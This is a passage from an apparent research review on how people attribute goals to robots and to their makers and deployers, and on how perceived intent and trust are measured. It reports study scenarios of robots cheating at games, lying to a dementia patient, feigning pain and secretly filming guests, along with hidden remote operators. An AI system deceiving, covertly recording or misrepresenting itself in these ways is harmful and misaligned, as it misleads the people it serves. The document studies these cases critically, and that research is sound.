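People also see intention in more serious acts. In Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues' *Perceived Morality of Robot and Human Transgressors* (2025), 720 online participants read a backstory about a robot or a human and then watched a video of that robot or human pushing a person over. They attributed similarly high intent to both. They credited a robot with more desire and moral knowledge if the backstory said it could feel, physically or socially, even though the video showed the same kind of shove each time. In the philosopher Kneer's experiment on lying, 399 participants were as willing to say that a robot had lied as that a human had, and they ascribed deceptive intentions to the robot and blamed it to a similar extent.

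How often people talk about a robot's mind depends partly on the question they are asked. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, cite experiments in which people were given two descriptions and preferred the one without a mental state, saying that a robot had "identified" the location of a box rather than that it "knew" where the box was. People may also deny that a robot has a mind shortly after describing its behaviour as if it had one. Thellman and Ziemke see no contradiction here, because the intentional stance does not require a belief in minds. For example, a woman can think "it wants to see what I'm doing" about a robot and still answer "of course not" when her daughter asks whether it is conscious.

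### Robots that cheat

The best-known experiments on attributing intentions to robots use rock-paper-scissors. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) describes the original study, by Short and colleagues (2010). In that study, the robot either played fairly, falsely announced that it had won, or changed its hand gesture after a loss so that it won. People spoke more to a robot that cheated, and they treated it more as an agent when it changed its gesture than when it only made a false announcement. A robot could falsely announce a win because it had misread the other player's hand, but a changed gesture is harder to explain without supposing that the robot was trying to win.

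Inverse planning offers one explanation for this. If a faulty hand sometimes jumped to another gesture at random, it would sometimes spoil a winning gesture. From a losing gesture, one of the two alternatives ties and the other wins, so two random jumps would both produce a win only a quarter of the time. A robot with the goal of winning would change its gesture only when it was losing, and always to the winning one. Two well-timed cheats are therefore strong evidence of a goal.

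A robot that cheats to lose doesn't seem to reveal a goal as clearly as one that cheats to win, although the Bayesian account predicts that it should. According to Yasuda and colleagues, Litoiu and colleagues tested this in 2015 with robots that cheated to win, to lose, or to tie from a winning or a losing position. People were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other condition. The Yale team's project report, on the grant database Grantome, adds that throwing away a winning hand did not lead people to see the robot as an agent at all. The Bayesian account could explain this if people start out thinking it very unlikely that a player wants to lose. The ties are harder to explain this way, because a robot that turns a loss into a tie also improves its own result.

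The Yale team instead proposes that humans have a specialised cheating detector, which evolved to protect them from exploitation. Another explanation is negativity bias, the tendency to blame bad outcomes on someone else. Under both explanations, people look harder for an intention when they have lost something. The woman may do this too. If she gives full weight to the night in the bedroom, when she lost some privacy, and none to the afternoon when the robot left her alone with her friend, her probability for fall detection stays at 0.64.

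Yasuda and colleagues tested whether cheating affects people differently from other rude behaviour. Eighty people each played 30 rounds against a small humanoid robot. After two of its losses, the robot cheated, swore, insulted the player or, as a control, stretched its hand, with 20 people in each condition. Participants reacted emotionally to all three offences, but they spoke much more after cheating. On average, 35% of the words a participant spoke during the game came in the two rounds in which the robot cheated, compared with 15% for insults, 10% for swearing and 7% for stretching. (The difference between cheating and insults was not quite statistically significant.) In written answers afterwards, participants were more likely to describe the cheating robot as an agent with beliefs, intentions or desires than the robot that stretched its hand.

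Those answers did not differ significantly between cheating and swearing or insults, so the experiment is weak evidence that cheating is unique. The measures are also biased towards cheating. Someone who has just lost a round unfairly has something to protest about, which will raise the word count whatever they think of the robot's mind. The coders counted "The robot rigged the game in his own favor" as attributing intentions to the robot, but cheating is hard to describe without doing so, whereas swearing can be described as "it swore".

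Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, analysed ratings from 179 people who had watched videos of the board game Battleship in which one player, a robot or a person, sometimes cheated by moving a ship out of the line of fire. Cheating raised the person's rating for intentionality from 5.02 to 5.81 on a seven-point scale, and the robot's from 4.91 to 5.29. The difference between these increases was not significant (p = 0.09), and Ullman and colleagues suspect that some participants found the single question about intentionality confusing. Cheating lowered the robot's rating for trustworthiness from 5.63 to 2.36, and the person's from 5.38 to 1.88. It also made the robot seem slightly more intelligent and the person slightly less. People therefore saw the cheating robot as slightly more skilled but less well-intentioned, which a single overall rating would have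 hidden.

### Which mistakes look mechanical

*Exploring the Influence of Human‑Likeness on Attributing Intentionality to Robot Errors*, by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, reviews the evidence on when a robot's mistake looks deliberate. In a 2021 experiment by Ciardo and colleagues, people performed a musical task with iCub, a humanoid robot. Participants attributed iCub's obviously mechanical errors to a design fault, but when it made a more humanlike error, they continued to explain its behaviour in terms of a mind.

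If people infer a household robot's goal from its behaviour, the way a fault looks can matter more than its cause. Suppose the same map error makes a home-care robot drive into a table leg one day and wait outside the bathroom door the next. The woman it cares for sees its wheels spinning at the table and thinks it is stuck. But waiting outside the bathroom is something a nosy person might do, so she starts to wonder why the robot is there.

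A robot's appearance may also affect how intentional its behaviour seems. Esposito and colleagues expect a humanlike robot's errors to look more deliberate than a mechanical-looking robot's, but they say that nobody has compared the two making the same error. Zerka's dissertation comes close by comparing robots with few and many humanlike features. The Yale team reports that motion alone can lead people to see a robot as an agent, despite how it looks. This fits Heider and Simmel's finding that people see intent in moving triangles. The impression from motion tends to fade soon after the object stops, unlike the lasting impression left by cheating.

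### Systematic errors

People sometimes misread a robot's social cues. When a person's gaze follows yours, it is a sign of shared attention. Malle, Fischer and colleagues, in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, point out that a robot can produce the same gaze with a simple algorithm and no understanding of what the other person means. People also infer one ability from another, so they may expect a robot that can tutor a child to notice the child choking on a toy, as any human tutor would. Arms and fingers also lead people to infer that a robot can perceive and act, while eyelashes, skin and clothing suggest that it has feelings and can tell right from wrong.

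The last of these inferences affects perceived intent most directly, since a face can make a robot seem kind before it has done anything. In Bayesian terms, the observer applies likelihoods learned from people. A concerned look is good evidence about a person because people who look concerned usually are. But a designer can give a robot the same look whatever the robot is for, so the look is equally likely under every goal and should not change the observer's beliefs about which goal the robot has. Malle and colleagues doubt that explaining this in advance will help much, citing a study in which children who had been shown the mechanical side of robots still interacted with them as socially as other children did.

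Malle and colleagues give the example of a robot that says "Hi, how are you?" but cannot answer when someone returns the question. That failure at least showed people the robot's limits. A robot that speaks through a language model can answer, and can also ask about the woman's hip. If it tells her it is there to keep her safe, that is still poor evidence of its goal, since a deployer can script the line. Fluent speech is also poor evidence of how the robot will move. If separate programs control its speech and its wheels, it may discuss falls sensibly while following whoever is walking. Jiang and colleagues' robots showed a similar mismatch between speech and movement even within a single model.

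People can also mistake a change in a robot's behaviour for opposition. Esposito and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Imamura and colleagues in which people who could not work out the logic behind a robot's complex behaviour tended to assume that it had intentions. If the behaviour then departed from its pattern, they interpreted the change as deliberate opposition. For example, if the home-care robot has come whenever the woman called over the past three weeks but stays in the hall today, she may conclude that it is refusing. A Bayesian observer would also consider a flat battery, a closed door and a software update, which are all more common reasons than defiance for a robot to stop coming. People who know little about robots may not think of these explanations, or may give them too little prior probability. In either case, the error is compatible with Bayesian reasoning from poor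 assumptions.

Projecting one's own goals onto a robot would also work through the prior. The daughter worries about falls, so fall detection is the first purpose she thinks of. A neighbour who has been burgled might assume it is a guard. Thellman and colleagues' results fit this idea, because their participants explained the robot's behaviour largely as they explained the person's. But none of these experiments measured participants' own goals and checked whether they attributed the same ones to the robot. People may also assume that a robot's senses are like their own. Thellman and Ziemke note that working out what a robot can perceive may be a different problem from doing so for a person. The woman might switch off the lamp before undressing and wonder why the robot doesn't turn away. Its camera works in the dark, so the lamp makes no difference to it, and she would be wrong to take its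 staying as a sign of interest.

An experiment by Edwards and Edwards (2022), which Esposito and colleagues also describe, is harder to reconcile with the Bayesian account. The researchers made clear to observers that someone else had programmed the actions of the humanoid robot Pepper, then had them watch it express opinions. The observers still attributed the opinions to Pepper's own choice, and did so more strongly when an opinion went against social expectations. Psychologists call this correspondence bias, and it also affects judgements of people. If a programmer chose the words, Pepper would have said them whatever its own inclinations, so they are no evidence about Pepper. The observers knew about the programming but gave it too little weight.

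Inverse planning is therefore better as a standard for what an observer *should* conclude than as a description of what people do conclude. It is also so flexible that a researcher can explain almost any answer afterwards by choosing a suitable prior. In a fair test, the researcher would ask the woman, before the robot does anything, how likely she thinks each goal is and how likely the robot would be to withdraw when visitors come if it had that goal. Suppose she gives the figures in the table. If she then moves to 0.94 after the visit, she has reasoned well, whether or not the robot is a fall detector. If she still says 0.64, she has not updated as she should under the model.

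Few studies have checked whether people who attribute goals to robots can predict what those robots will do. Thellman and Ziemke wrote in 2019 that this was largely untested, despite plenty of evidence that people attribute the goals. They recommend adapting the false-belief task from child psychology, in which someone moves an object while another person is away and the participant predicts where that person will look for it. For the home-care robot, a researcher could let the robot see the woman enter the kitchen, then cover its camera while she moves quietly to the bedroom. The researcher could then uncover the camera and ask her daughter which room the robot will search first.

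## How people infer the purposes of the maker and the owner

Even if the daughter correctly predicts which room the robot will search, she won't know where its recordings go. A robot that only detects falls and one that also informs an insurer could search the flat in the same way. To tell them apart, she has to ask who built the robot, who pays for it and who sees its data. People can misjudge the purposes of these organisations even when they have understood the robot's behaviour correctly.

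Most people can't investigate those organisations, so they rely on trust instead. Culley and Madhavan (2013), in *Trust in automation and automation designers*, draw on Lee and See's account, in which trust can replace supervision when nobody can monitor a system. They also describe trust as a social shortcut for making choices under uncertainty. This applies to a robot's designers at least as much as to the robot. The woman can watch the robot all day, but she can't attend the meeting where the company decides how long to keep her recordings. A year of faultless fall alarms gives her no reason to think that the people at that meeting care about her interests.

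### What people can go on

People usually learn a robot's stated purpose first. Clark and Fischer (2023) note in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* that most social robots come with a label such as "your companion" or "a receptionist", and that people have to work out the details over time.

People can infer from the setting whom a robot answers to. Clark and Fischer compare most social robots to employees, who act on somebody else's authority. If a server in a bakery insults a customer, the customer blames the server but holds the bakery legally responsible. In their list of such roles, a caretaker in a retirement home answers to the people who run the home, and a pet dog answers to its household. The woman's visitors may wrongly assume that her robot answers to her, because it stays in her flat and follows her about like a pet, but the agency installed it and chose its settings.

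Human employees sometimes step out of their role and reveal something about their employer. Clark once telephoned a hotel in California and asked the woman who answered to recommend other hotels nearby, and she told him that she was in South Dakota. A human carer might mention that the agency is short of money. Residents don't learn such things about the owner from a robot that sticks to its script.

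People can use a robot's brand to infer the maker's purposes, based on what they know of the company's other products and past conduct. Someone who knows a company for its security cameras will probably expect its robot to record. But the brand doesn't show the owner's purposes, since two agencies can buy the same robot for different reasons.

Payment is often better evidence of the deployer's purpose, though people can easily read too much into it. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the insurer receives her recordings, and then learns that it pays part of the robot's rental. She thinks an insurer would do this with probability 0.6 if it received the recordings and 0.1 if it did not. By Bayes' rule, her probability rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07), or 0.72. Then her daughter points out that broken hips are expensive, so an insurer might pay for fall detection alone. If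 the woman raises the second figure from 0.1 to 0.4, her probability becomes 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or about 0.39. The two results differ only because she can now think of an innocent reason for the payment. If people tend to look for a hidden catch in generous offers, as research on phantom costs suggests, many may stop at the first calculation.

People may also wonder whether a person is operating the robot, since they can't see its controls. According to Clark and Fischer, people sometimes suspect that somebody nearby is steering a robot, and they are often right, because many researchers secretly operate the robots in their experiments. If an employee steers a home robot by looking through its camera, the employee sees whatever the robot films.

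### The robot as a character that its makers stage

Clark and Fischer want to explain why people talk to robots as if they were alive while knowing that they are machines. They argue that people treat a social robot as a *depiction* of a social agent, much as they treat a hand puppet. Some of the machine's physical features, such as its shape and voice, represent a character that people imagine and play along with. A theatre audience does something similar when it watches Hamlet stab Polonius, knowing that the actor is unhurt.

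Clark and Fischer call the people responsible for a depiction its *authorities*. A robot's authorities are its designers, makers and owners. People can direct their feelings at the character and hold the authorities responsible. Viewers of a film grieve for a bereaved mother, while critics praise the actress who plays her. A pupil may blame a robot maths tutor for its mistakes but hold the school or the robotics company responsible. The woman could likewise grow fond of her robot and still distrust the agency that sent it.

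Some of Clark and Fischer's evidence shows people switching between the character and the machine. In Denmark, a serving robot gave a woman a glass of water and said "Cheers!" She said "Cheers" back, then turned to her companions and spoke Danish, a language the robot had not used, which would have been rude in front of a person. They also cite an experiment by Kahn and colleagues (2012), in which 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said that Robovie had feelings and 89% said that a person could sell it. These answers are compatible if the children had the character in mind for one question and the machine for the other.

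In a reply published alongside Clark and Fischer's article, Malle and Zhao separate the claim that robots *are* depictions from the claim that people *see* them as depictions. They think the first is roughly true of current robots but find little evidence for the second, because people often wrongly treat robots as autonomous. The experiment by Edwards and Edwards supports them, since observers credited Pepper with opinions that somebody else had programmed, which they would not have done if they had reliably kept the authorities in mind. Malle and Zhao expect that as robots become more autonomous, people will make the opposite mistake and fail to treat them that way.

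Ziemke and Thellman object that the theory has too many layers. A pedestrian who meets a driverless car at a crossing wonders whether it has seen her and intends to stop, but it is hard to say what character the car depicts. They prefer to say that she attributes beliefs and intentions to the car itself. But they accept that the car, the pedestrian and the people responsible for the car are separate parties. One can therefore reject the comparison with puppets and keep what Clark and Fischer say about makers and owners.

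Carroll (2023), in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy*, worries that social robots blur the distinction between the character and the physical prop, which can delight people but also confuse or mistreat them. Clark and Fischer give an example in their response. The humanoid robot Nao has realistic eyes, but its cameras are in its forehead and mouth, so someone who taped over its eyes for privacy would still be on camera.

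Healey, Howes and colleagues suggest that when an interaction with a robot goes wrong, people have to consider who made the robot, what it is supposed to do and whether a part has failed. If this is right, people have little reason to think about the maker of a robot that works smoothly, and they could go years without questioning a hidden purpose that never causes a fault.

### Telling people that a robot has an operator

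People may think about a robot differently when they believe a human is operating it. In another reply, Hortensius and Wiese cite a brain-imaging study in which a region involved in reasoning about minds was more active when people believed that a robot's action came from a human than when they believed it was pre-programmed.

Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, tested whether such a belief also changes trust. Thirty-three people visited a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for research. They pretended to check on a friend's home, where the robot Pepper would help them feed the cat. Pepper asked for their identification, told them to fill the cat's bowl, offered them a sudoku puzzle and invited them to dance.

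An experimenter operated Pepper remotely for all 33 participants. Seventeen of them knew this. They had seen the control room, and before each task the operator adjusted the robot and announced that it was ready. The researchers told the other 16 that Pepper was acting on its own.

The misinformed group rated Pepper as more sincere, averaging 6.36 against 5.16 (p = 0.038). The groups did not differ significantly in how capable, reliable, ethical, warm, competent or discomforting they found it. They also behaved similarly, as 13 of the 16 people who thought Pepper was autonomous showed their identification, compared with 12 of the 17 who knew about the operator.

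Pepper seemed more sincere to the people the researchers had misled about it. Perhaps participants thought an operator could have motives of their own, whereas a robot acting alone would have nothing to hide. Fallahi and colleagues suggest that the misled group may have credited Pepper with more agency (roughly, a mind that makes its own decisions), but they did not measure this.

The result is fragile. The researchers made 12 comparisons between the groups. If the story about the operator had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 46%. The researchers do not report checking whether participants believed the story. The group that knew about the operator was also more conscientious, scoring 85 against 70 on a personality scale, and had to wait through five check-ups. Either difference could have affected its ratings. The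 trust questionnaire covers benevolence, the ground of trust most relevant to whose interests a robot serves, but the researchers do not report a separate result for it.

*Autonomy, Agency, and Trust*, a follow-up paper by Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, argues that a robot's autonomy affects trust mainly through perceived agency. It cites an experiment by Trafton and colleagues in which trust increased as a robot gained freedom to decide. But it cites another by Holthaus and colleagues (2024) in which leading people to think of a robot as autonomous did not significantly change their trust. The effect on sincerity therefore needs a larger replication before anyone relies on it.

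At the research house, the operator was an experimenter, and the team explained everything to participants at the end. A company, however, could sell home robots as autonomous while its employees operated them from an office. Those employees could see into customers' bedrooms, and the customers might never find out. Customers who knew could at least close a door or choose when the operators worked. If Fallahi and colleagues' result holds up, such a company would also have an incentive to hide the operators, because its robots would seem more sincere to customers who did not know about them.

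### When somebody arranges the mismatch

People can misread a robot's purpose without anyone intending them to, perhaps because a leaflet is vague. They are deceived if the maker or deployer deliberately causes the false belief. For example, a care agency might advertise a robot as a companion so that residents don't ask about night staff.

The technology ethicist John Danaher distinguishes three ways a robot can deceive. It can misrepresent the outside world, for example by lying. It can display a state it lacks, such as pain. It can also conceal a function it has, such as recording video.

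A hidden function most directly misleads people about a robot's purpose. If a guest doesn't know that a cleaning robot records video, she probably won't realise what its owner wants the video for. A lie about the world doesn't necessarily mislead people about purpose. A frightened patient may believe a robot's false claim that a storm has passed and still understand that the robot is meant to calm her. Whether a display of pain misleads people about purpose depends on what the display is for. If a robot winces when a customer tries to return it, she may not realise that the company wants to discourage returns.

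Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, compared reactions to the three types. They recruited 507 people online, gave each of them one short story to read and kept 498 after screening the answers.

| Story | How deceptive (0 to 100) | Approval (−100 to 100) | Readers who thought only the robot was deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medical robot tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's, that her dead husband will be home soon | 62.4 | 22.7 | 79% |
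| A robot without feelings complains that it will be sore after helping a shop worker carry a couch | 60.4 | −39.3 | 75% |
| A cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest | 78.3 | −74.6 | 20% |

Readers disapproved most strongly of the secret filming, and this was the only story in which most of them, when asked, said that someone besides the robot had been deceptive. Of the readers, 111 named the rental's owner or manager, and only 16 named the programmer or creator. The article's abstract attributes this deception more to the designers than to the robot, but by these counts readers mainly held the owner or manager responsible. Rosero and colleagues suggest that people may see such a robot as a vessel through which someone else pursues their goals.

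Readers may hold the owner responsible when the robot has no use for what it gains. A cleaning robot has no use for footage of guests, so readers look for somebody who does. The lie to Maria is meant to help her, so there is less reason to suspect that anyone else benefits. But readers don't always identify whoever deployed the robot. In the couch story, researchers had placed the robot in the shop to study relationships between workers, but only one reader named them as deceptive, while 17 named the worker or her colleagues.

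These figures compare three stories that differ in the victim (a patient, a worker or a holidaymaker) and in who stands to gain, as well as in the type of deception. Readers might also have disapproved of the lie to Maria if its purpose had been to sell her something. The question about other deceivers invited readers to think of some, so fewer might have considered anyone besides the robot without prompting. In AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024), Rosero describes such studies as a baseline that further experiments can support or dispute. He expects in-person or simulated encounters with robots to reveal more about how people perceive deception.

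### Whether some deception is acceptable

Rosero and colleagues set out a case for allowing some deception when honesty conflicts with a more important norm. For example, you might praise a depressed friend's haircut because supporting your friend matters more than giving an accurate opinion. Many readers reasoned this way about Maria. When asked how they would justify the robot's behaviour, 58% said it was preventing harm or sparing her feelings, and only 10 people said nothing could justify the lie. For the secret filming, 24% mentioned security or checking the robot's work, and 58 people said nothing could justify it.

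Researchers disagree more about robots that pretend to have feelings. Critics say that these displays leave people open to manipulation and may gradually weaken their ability to respond to other people's social cues. Defenders reply that a display is not deceptive if it appears consistently in suitable situations and the robot's design gives people accurate expectations of what it can do. Because of this dispute, Rosero and colleagues expected more readers to be unsure whether the robot was deceptive in the couch story than in the other two, but they did not find this.

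The defence of harmless lies depends on who benefits, and the deceived person is badly placed to judge that. Suppose Maria's care home uses the lie because calm residents need fewer staff. Maria hears the same words and may feel the same relief, but the lie also saves the home money. She can't object, because she doesn't know that the robot is lying. The readers who approved were onlookers who knew all the facts of the story, so their approval is weak evidence of whether Maria's family would trust the robot after overhearing the lie.

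The cases differ in what the concealment itself achieves. In Maria's case, it spares her a truth that would hurt her, which is the reason people give to justify the lie. The rental owner doesn't need secrecy for security, the grounds on which twenty-three readers defended the filming after a story that mentioned recent robberies nearby. A notice saying that the robot records video would protect the house just as well and might deter burglars. The owner needs secrecy only to film guests who would refuse or behave differently if they knew. Similarly, the agency could tell the woman about the monthly activity summary without making her robot any worse at detecting falls. If it chooses not to, the most likely reason is that she would object.

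## Measuring perceived intent separately from perceived ability and trust

Suppose a researcher asks the woman how much she trusts her robot, from 0 to 7, and she answers 2. She might expect it to miss a fall, or she might expect it to catch every fall but also tell the agency what time she gets up. The maker could fix the first problem with a better sensor, but the agency would have to change what it collects to fix the second.

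A longer questionnaire doesn't separate perceived intent from perceived ability if the researcher averages all the answers. If a woman gives her robot 6 for reliability and 1 for goodwill, and her neighbour gives his robot 1 for reliability and 6 for goodwill, both robots average 3.5.

In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Malle and Ullman (2023) consider the question "Do you trust X?" too vague in many contexts. They think one question may be enough if it specifies the act, as in "Do you trust X to do Y?" For example, the woman could say separately whether she trusts the robot to call for help when she falls and whether she trusts it to keep her recordings from the insurer. Researchers who can't list the relevant acts in advance need a scale that covers the different reasons for trust.

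### Scales of performance and moral trust

*MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) provides the first version of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, with instructions. People rate a robot on 16 words or phrases from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("very"). Eight of them, such as "reliable" and "skilled", measure trust in the robot's capacity. The other eight, such as "sincere" and "has integrity", measure moral trust. The researcher averages each set. People can also tick "Does Not Fit" for any item, which then counts as missing.

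The second version has 20 items and adds a benevolence subscale. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists the subscale's four items as "benevolent", "kind", "considerate" and "has goodwill". Ullman had asked 92 people to sort 41 trust-related terms into two to six unlabelled groups. 74% made at least four groups, although fewer would have been less work, and "caring" and "kind" were among the most common names people gave the groups.

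People can distinguish the concept of benevolence from those of competence and honesty, but they may not separate them when they judge a particular robot. Malle and Ullman report that correlations between subscales are often above 0.50, and that statistical analyses typically find only two groups of items. However, in the last study of Ullman's dissertation, information about an agent's kindness changed ratings of benevolence more than it changed ratings on the other subscales.

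In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, Jelínek and Fischer (2023) used the measure after each stage of a guessing game that people played with a small humanoid robot. When the robot became mean or played against its teammate, moral trust fell significantly (p = 0.003), but performance trust did not change significantly (p = 0.07). Technical problems left only 14 people in the analysis, too few to conclude that performance trust stayed the same.

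Published evidence that the second version is valid is still limited. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust* (2024) credits Malle and Ullman's paper with meeting 23% of the database's guidelines for developing a scale, partly because many of the details are in Ullman's dissertation. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) argues that the measure may not work reliably in real encounters because its developers validated it with written descriptions of robots.

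Even a valid benevolence score would not show what the woman thinks the robot is for. She might give it 1 for "kind" because she thinks it informs on her, or because she sees it as a cold piece of plastic. She might also find the robot kind but distrust the agency. A researcher can detect that distrust by having her rate the robot, its maker and its deployer separately on the same four items.

### The older scale of trust and distrust

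Researchers who study trust in AI most often use a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Seven statements are positive, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are negative. One negative statement expresses suspicion of the system's "intent, action, or outputs", but someone who agrees with it might be suspicious of any of the three.

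Many researchers reverse the scores on the negative items and average all 12 items into a single score. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this practice with 1,485 people online. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and the AI performed badly in one of the two. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a single score, though even this model missed one of the researchers' cut-offs for a good fit. They recommend averaging the seven trust items and the five distrust items separately, because a middling or low overall score could reflect either distrust or ignorance of the system. They also acknowledge that people sometimes misread negative statements, which could make a single attitude look like two separate ones.

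A separate distrust score still doesn't isolate perceived bad intent. The inaccurate chatbot in this experiment made false claims, such as 50 being bigger than 5,000. It had no obvious motive for making them, but its average distrust score was 4.81, compared with 2.31 for the accurate chatbot. Researchers can't tell from a high score on this scale whether people think the machine is trying to deceive them or is just incompetent.

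### Performance, process and purpose

Chancey and colleagues (2017) adapted an older questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor to match Lee and See's three grounds for trust, with a separate score for each. They reclassified its questions about perceived reliability as performance, understandability as process and faith as purpose. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), a study of robots that help with feeding and bathing, used seven statements reworded from Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire, such as "The robot performs reliably". People rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5.

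The purpose subscale is poorly named. Madsen and Gregor's faith items concern believing a system's advice without being sure it is right. The woman could believe every fall alarm in this way and still think the agency installed the robot to watch her. A high score shows confidence beyond the evidence, but not what she thinks the robot is for or whether she approves.

A 2024 study in *Human Factors* compared the Chancey and Jian scales using data from 129 students across four flight-simulator experiments, in which an imperfect automated alarm assisted them. The researchers used a multilevel factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people answer in similar ways and separates changes in one person's answers over time from differences between people. Performance, process and purpose emerged as distinct factors in Chancey's scale, as did trust and distrust in Jian's. But the two scales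 were only weakly related. Jian's trust factor modestly predicted all three of Chancey's factors, and the distrust factor predicted none of them.

The choice of scale had already affected the results of the separate experiments. When participants had three tasks instead of two, their trust rose on Jian's scale but not on Chancey's. In another experiment, a heavier workload lowered trust on Chancey's scale but not on Jian's. So if one team reports that trust in its robot fell and another that it held steady, the difference may come from their questionnaires. Anyone comparing studies should first check which scale each team used, which items it dropped or reworded, and whether it combined trust with distrust.

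None of the four experiments varied the purpose of the alarm system, so this analysis can't show whether Chancey's purpose subscale responds to a change in purpose.

### Whether people explain a robot by its goals

Marchesi and colleagues (2019) developed the InStance test to find out whether people explain a robot's behaviour by its goals or by its mechanism. Each of the 34 items shows three pictures of the humanoid robot iCub in an everyday scene. Participants move a slider between a mechanical description of the scene and one that refers to the robot's mental states, and the researcher averages the slider positions, which range from 0 to 100. For the home-care robot, the two descriptions might be "its sensor detected movement at the door" and "it wanted to know who had come in".

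A high score means that someone takes the intentional stance, but it doesn't show which goal they attribute to the robot. A resident who thinks it wants to protect her and one who thinks it wants to spy on her could get the same score. A low score doesn't rule out suspicion either. The woman might describe everything the robot does in terms of sensors and still be sure that the agency is using those sensors against her.

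### Comparing predictions with preferences

A researcher can also study perceived intent without mentioning trust or motives. The woman predicts what the robot will do in a situation and says what she would choose for it to do. The proportion of situations in which the two answers differ is her *perceived misalignment*:

M = (1/n) × Σ [pᵢ ≠ wᵢ]

Here n is the number of situations, pᵢ is her prediction for situation i and wᵢ is her own choice. The bracket equals 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If the researcher also records what the robot does, the answers might look like this:

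| Situation | She predicts | She would choose | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend visits | It stays | It leaves the room | Stays |
| She undresses | It keeps filming | It turns away | Keeps filming |
| She tells it to go | It stays | It leaves the room | Leaves the room |
| She falls in front of it | It calls for help | It calls for help | Calls for help |

Her perceived misalignment is 0.75, but the real gap between her wishes and the robot's behaviour is 0.5, because the robot does leave when she tells it to. Her predictions are wrong in one situation out of four. A trust score would not have shown that she is mostly right about the robot but wrongly believes she can't send it away.

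Four situations are too few for a reliable estimate. If each question has two possible answers, someone who guesses at random will show a gap of 0.75 or more about 31% of the time. With 12 situations, this falls to about 7%.

A gap can also reflect doubts about the robot's ability. If she predicts that the robot won't reach her in the kitchen, it may be because she thinks it can't get over the doorstep. The researcher should either use actions she knows the robot can perform or ask what it will *try* to do and, separately, whether it will succeed. The situations also have to be ones where the goals being compared would lead the robot to act differently.

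### Free-text explanations and refusals

An open question such as "Why did the robot follow you into the bedroom?" lets people give a motive the researcher had not thought of. Two people then code the answers independently. For perceived intent, they need to record the goal, whose goal it is (the robot's, the maker's or the deployer's) and whether it serves the person who answered. They also need a category for answers that give only a mechanical cause, such as "it has a motion sensor".

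The coders should report how far they agree beyond chance. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the proportion of answers on which they agree and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85% and would agree on 60% by chance, κ is 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63. Coders can agree and still misunderstand the answers. A participant who says "It wants to see me" may really believe this about the robot or may just be describing its movements quickly, so the researcher should ask a follow-up question.

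People's behavior toward a robot provides evidence that doesn't depend on their choice of words. In *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (2022), a person and a robot search for targets. After each round, the person decides whether to integrate the robot's score before finding out what it collected. Refusing suggests low trust, but it doesn't alone show whether the person expects the robot to be useless or selfish, so the study also uses the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust.

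Some refusals suggest a more specific concern. If the woman covers the camera but keeps the robot's alarm button within reach, she is probably worried about the recordings. If she leaves the camera uncovered but wears a second alarm round her neck, she probably doubts that the robot will notice a fall. A researcher can record these actions and ask about her reasons soon afterwards. Switching the robot off or taking over its controls is harder to interpret.

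Behaviour and ratings don't always agree, and Everett, Claessens and colleagues treat trust and trusting behaviour as distinct in their review of trust in AI. In the 2023 experiment reported in *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, for example, people relied on a robot partner slightly more than on a human one (28% against 22%) and gave the robot a higher score on the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (3.87 against 3.31). But on a simple trust rating during the task, the human scored higher (3.66 against 3.30). These differences are small compared with the variation between people and could be due to chance. Still, two teams that each used only one of these measures could have reported opposite results.

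### Answers that mislead

People may think that words such as "principled" make no sense for a machine. When researchers described a non-humanoid robot in a fire evacuation, some people answered that such words did not apply to that robot, or to any robot. The frequency of these answers changed when the researchers described a humanoid robot playing a game, even for words that people had said did not apply to any robot.

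The "Does Not Fit" option lets people skip items that would be meaningless to answer, but it makes the average harder to interpret. Suppose 20 of 30 residents tick it for every benevolence item and the other ten give an average of 6. That score would describe only the third of residents who think a robot can be kind. If fewer people tick the option for a second robot, the two averages come from different groups of people. Researchers should report how many people ticked it for each item. They should also ask about the goodwill of the robot's maker and deployer, since a deploying agency, for example, can certainly lack it.

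People may agree with a moral statement about a robot without believing that the robot has good intentions. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, adapted a questionnaire about managers for a simulated robot. One of its benevolence items is "The robot would not knowingly do anything to hurt me." A participant could agree strongly because she thinks the robot doesn't know anything.

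Rewording can change what a scale measures, and Scharowski and colleagues advise retesting a questionnaire after any change. But Esterwood, Bhatti and Robert find no compelling reason to prefer a scale made for a particular type of agent until there is evidence that it works better.

Questions can also suggest a motive. Someone who had never thought about the insurer may start to after reading "Do you think the robot is collecting evidence against you?" The InStance test has a similar risk because each item offers an explanation that attributes a mind to the robot. Asking an open question first avoids this, and a later list of possible purposes should include harmless ones and "something else".

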